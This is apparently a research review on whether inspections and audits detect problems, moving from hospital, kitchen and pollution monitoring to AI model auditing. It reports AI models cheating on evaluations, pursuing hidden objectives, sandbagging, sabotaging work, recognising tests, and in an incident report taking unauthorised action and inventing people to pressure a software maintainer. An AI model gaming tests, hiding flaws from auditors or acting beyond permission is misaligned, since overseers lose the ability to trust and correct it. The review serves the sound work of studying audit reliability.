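Smaller effects are possible. Hospitals that had notice of the inspection fell short on 3.5% of scores. If surprise visits revealed another 2.5 percentage points, as the interval allows, inspectors would find about 70% more failures, an increase that would matter to a regulator.

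The trial also could not test whether hospitals perform better day to day when they know inspectors might come at any time, which is half the argument for surprise visits. The hospitals in the trial all believed they knew the date of their inspection.

The only direct test before the Danish trial was in Australia. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the plan for the Danish trial, reports that Australian organisations got lower ratings on short-notice visits than on their previous announced ones. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and because the visits took place at different times, some organisations may have got worse in between.

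### When behaviour follows the schedule

Air pollution monitoring gives clearer evidence that organisations respond to known inspection dates. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

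The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution around these stations on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Very little else follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. It disappeared when a station closed and never appeared around stations that measured every day.

The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, but almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Counties over the limit face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal money for highways. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

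A gap of 7% can decide whether a county passes. One of the limits in force during the study was an average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Suppose the air contains 16 on ordinary days and 7% less, 14.9, on monitored days. The county passes with a monitored average of 14.9, although the true average over the six days is 15.8. This example goes slightly beyond Zou's result, since the 7% applies to risky periods and not the whole year, and a satellite that passes once each morning doesn't measure quite what a ground station does.

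The EPA could have prevented this with random dates or daily measurement. It decided that a random schedule would be too expensive to administer. By its 1993 cost figures, daily measurement at the roughly 600 stations on the six-day schedule would add $12 million a year to the roughly $48 million cost of the whole network.

Kitchens react to warning of an inspection within hours. Some buildings, such as shopping centres, contain several food businesses that an inspector visits on the same trip, so every business after the first can anticipate its inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used this to study food inspections in Los Angeles County. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations in surprise inspections than in anticipated ones, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. An inspector who tires or hurries as the day goes on would produce a similar pattern,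 so the result depends on separating that effect from the effect of the warning. The warning was also very short, and a kitchen with a week's notice could presumably hide more.

The Los Angeles and Danish results are compatible. If surprise had raised the Danish failure rate by the same 16.3%, the rate would have gone from 3.5% to about 4.1%. Ehlers and colleagues observed that same 0.6-point gap and could not distinguish it from chance.

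In May 2020, during the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began using video calls for routine inspections of food businesses serving vulnerable populations. The calls gave these kitchens more warning of an inspection, and the inspector saw only what somebody pointed the camera at. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) links this kind of advance warning to weaker detection and deterrence.

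Even an unannounced inspection doesn't show an inspector an ordinary week. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrives without notice, but everyone on the wards soon knows it is there. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

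Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (interval 0.01 to 0.22), which would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks. Major teaching hospitals had a larger gap of 0.38 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only about five of 1,000 shuffles of the inspection dates produced a drop as large. Hospitals also admitted about as many patients as usual, so they were not just turning people away during inspections.

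The hospitals had no inspection date to prepare for, so this effect came from being watched rather than from advance notice. It also didn't come from the things inspectors concentrate on, since infections and other standard safety measures barely changed. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports that the researchers thought doctors and nurses were generally more alert under intense observation. The inspectors saw hospitals that were slightly safer than they would be a week later.

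Across these cases, organisations seem to respond most when failure has serious consequences and a temporary change is easy to make. The counties Zou studied responded when they were near the limit. The areas with the biggest gaps also tended to have many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they can probably cut back for a day fairly easily. In the Danish trial, where failure had no consequences, any effect was too small to detect. However, only Zou compared places with different amounts at stake, and hospitals, kitchens and counties differ in many other ways.

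### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen used software to make the temporary change with almost no effort. Regulators used to test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. In September 2015 the EPA announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. During the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

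Zou compares his polluting counties to these cars because both polluted less than normal only while someone was measuring. Measuring on random dates would stop a county from timing its cuts, since it needs to know the date in advance. The cars were a harder problem for inspectors because Volkswagen's software responded to the conditions of the test, which it would have detected on any date and in any laboratory.

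The fixed procedure was meant to ensure that different laboratories got the same result for the same car, and it did. The laboratories could all have agreed that the cars were clean. More tests, or more careful ones, would not have helped as long as they followed the same procedure. Researchers found the pollution using a less repeatable method. They attached measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where traffic, hills and weather affect the results.

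An auditor who suspects this kind of behaviour can make the test look like normal use or measure normal use directly. AI models can also recognise tests, even when nobody has programmed them to.

### When preparation is a benefit

Preparing for an inspection can be a way of cheating, but it can also make a place safer, which is the purpose of inspecting it. If a restaurant repairs its refrigerator because the inspector is coming, its customers are better off. Hospital accreditation bodies usually set dates six to twelve months ahead, partly to give hospitals time to improve. On this view, a regulator should want organisations to know exactly what the inspectors will check.

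This argument is strongest when the items checked are themselves the harms. In the earlier example, publishing the list got 20 of 100 items fixed. Suppose those 20 items account for 80% of the danger. If each fix costs 3, publishing the list removes 80% of the danger and hiding it removes none. If each fix costs 1, hiding the list is still better, because the company fixes everything. So the argument depends on both expensive fixes and a list whose author knew where the worst dangers were.

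It is much weaker when the items are only proxies for the harm. A pressure sore is a harm, whereas a chart of how often staff turned the patient is evidence about pressure sores, and staff can fill it in without turning anyone. Braithwaite and Braithwaite favour counting sores and restrained residents for this reason, although they warn that managers who expect questions about restraints will have a doctor's order ready for each one.

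The benefit also has to last. People near Zou's monitoring stations breathed cleaner air on monitored days, and some patients survived in inspection weeks who would otherwise have died, but conditions soon returned to normal in both cases. A regulator who wants lasting improvement should consider how quickly an organisation can fix an item and how quickly it can undo the fix. A week's notice is enough to clean a kitchen but not to heal a deep pressure sore or train a new team of nurses. Short notice therefore makes a check on sores or training only slightly less reliable, while a check on cleanliness should be unannounced.

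Preparation also takes time, and the Danish doctors objected to the hours they spent on it. Those hours are wasted if they go into documents that nobody will use after the inspectors leave.

The same list of checks can include some items where preparing for the audit improves safety and others where it may improve only the audit result. A developer that encrypts its model weights because it knows auditors will check has made them harder to steal for as long as the encryption stays on. But a developer that knows which 200 dangerous questions the auditors will put to its chatbot can train it to refuse those 200 while it still answers other dangerous questions.

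## Do AI auditors agree with one another?

No study seems to have had two auditors separately examine the same AI developer and compare their findings, as the nurses and government teams did in Australian nursing homes. Auditing games, in which several teams look for a flaw planted in one model, provide more evidence about detection than about agreement, as does a re-review of New York City's hiring-tool audits. But narrower tests show that careful testers can get very different numbers from the same model, sometimes from the same recordings of its behaviour.

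### One set of runs, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not mean the model can run for two hours.

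The model often cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, so the result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
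|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Two auditors could read identical transcripts, make no mistakes and still publish very different figures. The first two intervals overlap, so those estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only "11 hours" or "71 hours" would not know that. Leaving out the cheating is not a neutral compromise either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a capable model.

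A shared rule for scoring cheating would easily remove this disagreement, but the right rule depends on the question. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for an auditor who wants to know how much legitimate work the model can do. An auditor who worries about a model ignoring its instructions might count a successful exploit as evidence of skill. Auditors also have to notice the cheating before they can apply any rule. An auditor who missed half of it would report a longer time horizon than METR, even using METR's rule.

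METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Auditors can therefore disagree about a measurement and still agree on the verdict. In the catheter study, by contrast, physicians agreed on most items but not on how many catheters were inappropriate. Two auditors of OpenAI's model, though, might agree only because both relied on the scores OpenAI had shared.

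### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, scored by how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

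| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from runs with different reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Effort hardly changes the Provider Adapter score but moves the Standard score by as much as 45 points. Two testers following a protocol that specified the Standard harness but not the effort could therefore report 17.5% and 62.7%.

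OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The Standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results are consistent with its finding.

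Each harness has a valid use. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its own company designed for it. Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did so too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so about 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

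If every auditor used the Standard harness at maximum effort, they would probably all report about 63%. They would also all underestimate what a customer can get from the model with OpenAI's own features switched on. That matters little in a puzzle game, but the same underestimate in a test of hacking skill could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

### Two institutes test the same models

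The closest thing to a reliability test comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), each institute designed six tasks, built its own test environment, and ran all 12 tasks on the same three AI models.

In one task, the model arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. It works from notes showing that its employer may sue the other company, and it must not reveal this to that company. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. A fourth AI model judged both institutes' results using the same yes-or-no criteria. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

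| Tasks | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the table's six rows, the institutes are within 5 points of each other. This is more encouraging than the reading of Baek and colleagues, who take the differences as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with separately built software. Part of the remaining gap on Korea's tasks comes from how the institutes counted. Singapore stopped runs after 60 steps, and the percentages leave out the 17 runs on these tasks that this limit cut off. Korea used a different limit, which cut off none. If the 17 runs count as failures, the three models succeeded fully in 12, 20 and 10 of their 60 runs in Singapore, and in 12, 19 and 11 in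 Korea.

Model B's results on Singapore's tasks are the exception. The model succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in one country and 21 of 60 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 100 comparisons, although there are six comparisons here. The institutes disagreed about how often the model completed the task, but their results on leaks were nearly identical. The model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

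Similar totals can also hide disagreement about particular tasks. On Singapore's tasks, Singapore recorded 14 full successes for Model C and Korea recorded 16. But on one task, handling the arrival of new employees, Korea recorded an 80% success rate and Singapore recorded at most 40%. Differences on other tasks must have offset this one, much as errors on separate standards partly cancelled out in the nursing homes' total scores.

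Even the ranking of models could differ between the two institutes. On Korea's tasks, Singapore found that Model A met the smallest share of correctness criteria of the three models (86.4%), while Korea found that it met the largest (90.2%). But both institutes found Model B the safest on both sets of tasks.

The institutes' environments differed in several ways at once, so the results do not show which difference mattered. Both used an AI model to play the human user, but in Korea the tested model had to call this "user" as a tool, while in Singapore the two took turns. In around 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as the assistant. For some tasks, Korea used live services and Singapore used imitations. Models in Korea's environment also failed more often before reaching the risky part of a task. For Model C on Korea's tasks, these failures left 19.1% of the safety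 criteria untested in Korea's environment, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's.

The test covers only part of what auditors do. The institutes agreed on the tasks, the criteria and the judge in advance, so neither could decide on its own what to examine. Auditors who chose their own tasks would probably agree less, as usability evaluators did.

### Different judgments of the same record

The Singaporean and Korean institutes belong to a network of ten, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to UK AISI (2026), the British member. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint test, part of which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran two AI models through 156 tasks per language, then sent the records to the other institutes with a detailed guide to labelling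 them.

People who read the same record sometimes reached different conclusions. Some felt they had to choose "pass" or "fail" where others wrote "not applicable". They also disagreed about what the tasks required, such as whether a model may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name.

Two AI judges also labelled the records. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. People passed roughly 35% of tasks overall. A judge that also passed 35% would agree with them on about 55% of tasks by chance, so disagreement on 41% gives a kappa of only 0.1, which is close to guessing. Disagreement on 15% gives 0.67. These kappas are rough because the judges were usually more lenient than the people.

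A common cause of disagreement was a model that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed the model for going along with the request, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. One sentence in the instructions would resolve this, but whoever writes them would have to anticipate the case.

Singapore and Korea tried to avoid this in their later test by making each criterion a matter of fact. They asked whether an email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Each run had many criteria, so a fairer comparison with the earlier test is the share of runs with complete agreement. That was 91.7% for Singapore, which leaves disagreement on about 8% of runs, still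 well below the earlier test's 15%. The tasks, models and languages had also changed, but the improvement fits the Ugandan pharmacy study, where inspectors agreed more on what they could observe than on what they had to judge.

Factual criteria did not remove all disagreement. In one run, the model had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing the secrets they contained, but it read only the titles. The AI judge called this safe because the model had never seen the secrets. The person checking the judge said the run had not tested the model's ability to leave them out. An auditor faces the same choice between "safe" and "untested" when a developer has no recorded incidents because it hardly monitors its models.

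### Disagreement by luck

Some disagreement arises because a model's performance varies between attempts, whoever the auditor is. In another part of the network's exercise, institutes from Britain, the European Union and Australia gave two models a set of 79 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 39. If the first model solved its 45 inconsistent tasks half the time, an auditor who ran the full set twice, with one attempt per task each time, would get different results on about 28% of the 79 tasks.

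Seah and colleagues found that repeating a test reduced uncertainty about the success rate over the first five attempts, after which the uncertainty levelled off. The results on fraud and leaks came from a single run in each language, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. A study of agreement between auditors would need each auditor to repeat her own tests, so that readers could distinguish differences between auditors from differences between runs.

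The same exercise suggests that it is hard to guess which settings a protocol needs to fix. The institutes found that rewording the models' instructions, removing one of their programming tools and doubling the amount of text they could process before stopping made little difference. Changing the randomness of the models' output reduced one model's success but did not affect the other's. In ARC-AGI-3, however, a setting that many testers might have overlooked changed scores by tens of points. Whoever writes a protocol would have to test the settings on each new generation of models instead of deciding once what to standardise.

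### Can another auditor repeat a published audit?

A second auditor can repeat an audit only if the first one explained what she did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Each type of information got 0 if it was missing, 1 if the coverage was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive.

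| Information in the report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| Methods | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Evaluators' access and resources | 0.35 |
| How evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. Even so, the poor disclosure of access, which scored 0.35, makes the tests much harder to repeat. A tester who can switch off a model's safety filters will get different results from one who can't, and readers can't interpret the difference without knowing what access each tester had. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes all scored zero for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Disclosure also varied within companies, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

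Some newer reports disclose more. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the model versions it could use and says it could read the model's raw reasoning. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. According to METR, both sides understood that this review was for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If developers have that power over several auditors, the published audits may agree more than the auditors do, because developers are most likely to block the dissenting ones.

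Outside the leading AI companies, auditors do not share a list of what to measure. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that look at how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The documents assessed 33 qualities in total, and one document used "trust" as a heading for six other qualities, including fairness and security. Another claimed to audit whole systems for recognising skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. Two auditors could therefore both certify a product as trustworthy without testing any of the same qualities. The literature search dates from November 2024 and healthcare was the most common field, so these findings may not describe audits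 of the most advanced models.

Nearly two-thirds of the documents also described joint audits, which involved people in three roles on average. Davis and colleagues give the example of a radiologist and a data scientist who go through every case an AI system got wrong. Working together may well produce a better audit, but it hides disagreement unless the auditors first record separate scores, as King County's restaurant inspectors did. AI auditors working jointly could do the same with almost no extra work.

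Legally required audits will not by themselves show whether auditors agree. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year, which should eventually produce a long series of reports. But if two firms audit different platforms, a difference between their verdicts could come from the platforms or from the firms. The same problem arises when a platform changes auditors, because the platform will have changed too. To measure agreement, a regulator would need two firms to audit the same platform in the same year, for at least a sample of the obligations.

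## Do deeper AI audits find more?

Auditors with more access to an AI model have more ways to find flaws in it. To test whether they find more, researchers have trained a flaw into a model and given the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is. More access helped in some of these tests, but in others it distracted the auditors or didn't stop them from accusing harmless models. The results also depended heavily on how well the model hid the flaw.

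### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system queries and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the system. The table splits this last kind into training data and company records, because they reveal different things.

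| Access | What the auditor can learn | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What the system does with the inputs she tries | What it does with other inputs |
| Model internals | Information the model holds but does not express; what it can do after further training | Signals she can't interpret; how the company uses the model |
| Training data | What the company taught the model, on purpose or by accident | Behaviour that no single document would suggest |
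| Documents and staff | Whether the company follows its own safety practices | Anything that nobody wrote down or will admit |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. An answer to a query is clearly the system's own behaviour, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. Query tests are also cheap, and auditors can use the same ones on very different systems, so they are the easiest tests to put into a shared protocol. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice.

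Outside auditors rarely get much more than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported in January that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have also had no access to developers' live internal systems, and METR piloted the first embedded assessment only in March 2026. Most of the experiments below were therefore done on models with public weights or by a developer's own staff.

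### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues describe an "auditing game". They trained a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored instead of doing the task well. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the teams can't repeat the game because they now know the objective.

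Researchers can run AI agents through the same game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports results for an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internal states. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

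This gain is smaller than it sounds. If each agent has a 13% chance of success and they work independently, four agents are enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. Anthropic's agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step failed to recognise some correct answers.

Anthropic found that the internal tools and the training-data search were key to winning the game. This is good evidence that deeper access can matter, although Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent. In one example, an agent used an internal tool and guessed from the results that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed the guess.

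### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests whether such results hold for other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One copy quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 56 models in all.

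An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes varied texts for the model to complete | Queries | 58.0% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | Queries | 53.2% |
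| A second AI that writes openings for the model's answers | Queries | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | Queries | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal states towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although a developer's public interface may not allow all of them. Tools that use internals helped with the easiest models, which the researchers had trained on documents and with the weaker concealment method. Five such tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower than chat alone.

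The type of training mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why a useful tool might not help. Agents often ignored it. When given a tool that had the model complete text the agents wrote, they never used it in two-thirds of runs. Other tools distracted them from good lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue theories from the summaries. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have.

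These results are about access, not time, because every run had the same limit on how much the agent could write. Using a tool therefore left less room for everything else. *How to train your model organism* (2026) builds this tradeoff into its audits by giving an agent 15 turns and counting a look at the model's internals as two. With a higher limit, an agent might not have to choose. The AuditBench agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model or a human expert might make better use of the same tools.

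### Better detection can first reduce agreement

The 16 repeated runs can also be used to calculate how often two identical auditors would agree. One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, and the table shows results for one version of it. The last two columns are calculated from every possible pair of runs. Overlap here means that, of the pairs in which at least one run found the behaviour, this is the share in which both did.

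| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Pairs with the same result | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 16 | 88% | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, which lists concepts active inside the model | 8 of 16 | 47% | 30% |
| Activation oracle, which describes internal states in words | 14 of 16 | 77% | 76% |
| A second AI that writes openings for answers | 15 of 16 | 88% | 88% |

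Auditors with chat alone agree as often as auditors with the best tool, because almost all of those with chat alone miss the behaviour. Auditors with a moderately good tool disagree about half the time, since some find the behaviour and others don't. A regulator who saw agreement fall after auditors gained deeper access might conclude that the access had made them less reliable, even though more of them were finding the behaviour. Overlap, by contrast, rises with each row of the table.

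These results cover one behaviour in one model, and they probably look better than they should because Sheshadri and colleagues used that model while developing their tools. But the pattern follows from the arithmetic and would appear wherever the detection rate rises from near zero to near 100%.

### False alarms

A test that allows ten guesses for one planted behaviour is generous, because an auditor can pass with nine wrong guesses. Other experiments have included harmless models to see whether auditors would flag them.

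In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A model sandbags when it hides its true ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

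After 160 person-hours with queries and some access to the models' internals, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they caught the second sandbagger but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had labeled all five harmless without testing them.

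The extra access did improve detection. Further training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also improved some harmless models, so better performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because the training removes sandbagging more reliably than it identifies which models are doing it, Taylor and colleagues recommend it for removal.

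Anthropic's staff faced a much easier task in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of the five models sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and had not been trained to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job before real releases then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly.

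The agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged individual incriminating transcripts, but the averages hid this evidence because the harmless models also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is a small but direct example of the value of discretion, since he had the same evidence as the agent but chose which leads to follow. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones.

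Auditors succeeded in two hours in one game but failed with 240 person-hours in the other. The games differ in many ways, but the obvious explanation is that only the models in the harder game were trained to fool auditors.

Queries alone can be enough to audit a simple model. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang trained small models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 pieces of clinical information. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unflawed models, which hardly improved its descriptions of how they worked. An auditor can use queries to explore 25 inputs quite thoroughly, but not the full range of text that a chatbot accepts.

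Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A developer who received such an audit would have to check every item before acting on it.

Astra audited each model three times and found the same 23 of the 24 planted flaws each time, so repeating the audit found no more. A script that followed a fixed search procedure found all 24. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what kinds of flaw they had planted, so its result shows how well a protocol can do when its author knows what to look for.

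### What a planted flaw cannot show

Researchers who plant flaws in a model know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share an auditor finds. In principle, the auditor could use that detection rate to estimate how many natural flaws the model has. Suppose she finds seven of ten planted flaws, along with 14 natural ones. If natural flaws are as likely to be found as planted ones, she has found about 70% of them, and the model has about 20. If they are half as likely to be found, it has about 40.

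Nobody knows whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than flaws that develop gradually. According to work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, the narrow training that plants a flaw changes a small and readable part of the model, which may make the flaw easier to find. But researchers often train their models specifically to resist auditors, and Taylor and colleagues think this may make them harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

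Auditors in these games also know more than real auditors do. AuditBench's agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real model may have no serious flaws or dozens. Many detection methods require even more knowledge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews several and finds that the auditor must already know which behaviour to look for, and usually needs labelled examples of it. Its own method compares the suspect model with a clean version. In a real audit, the obvious model to compare against is the developer's previous one, which may have the same flaw.

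In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), the auditor takes another approach and trains the model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has so far worked in controlled settings, but nobody has properly compared it with the alternatives.

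In all of these experiments, the planted flaw is in a model, not in a company, where it could be a forged test record or a manager who overrules the safety team. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether documents and interviews, which make up much of deep access to a developer, help auditors find more.

### How many runs are enough?

Depth also includes how many times an auditor repeats a test. A model that misbehaves in a small share of attempts can easily pass a test that is repeated only a few times. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people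 to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

If every run has the same chance *p* of such behaviour, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run has a 10/122 (8.2%) chance of revealing the behaviour, five runs would reveal it at least once about 35% of the time, and 30 runs about 92% of the time. Two auditors with five runs each would reach different conclusions 45% of the time by chance. With 30 runs each, they would differ 14% of the time.

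The runs were not alike, however. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

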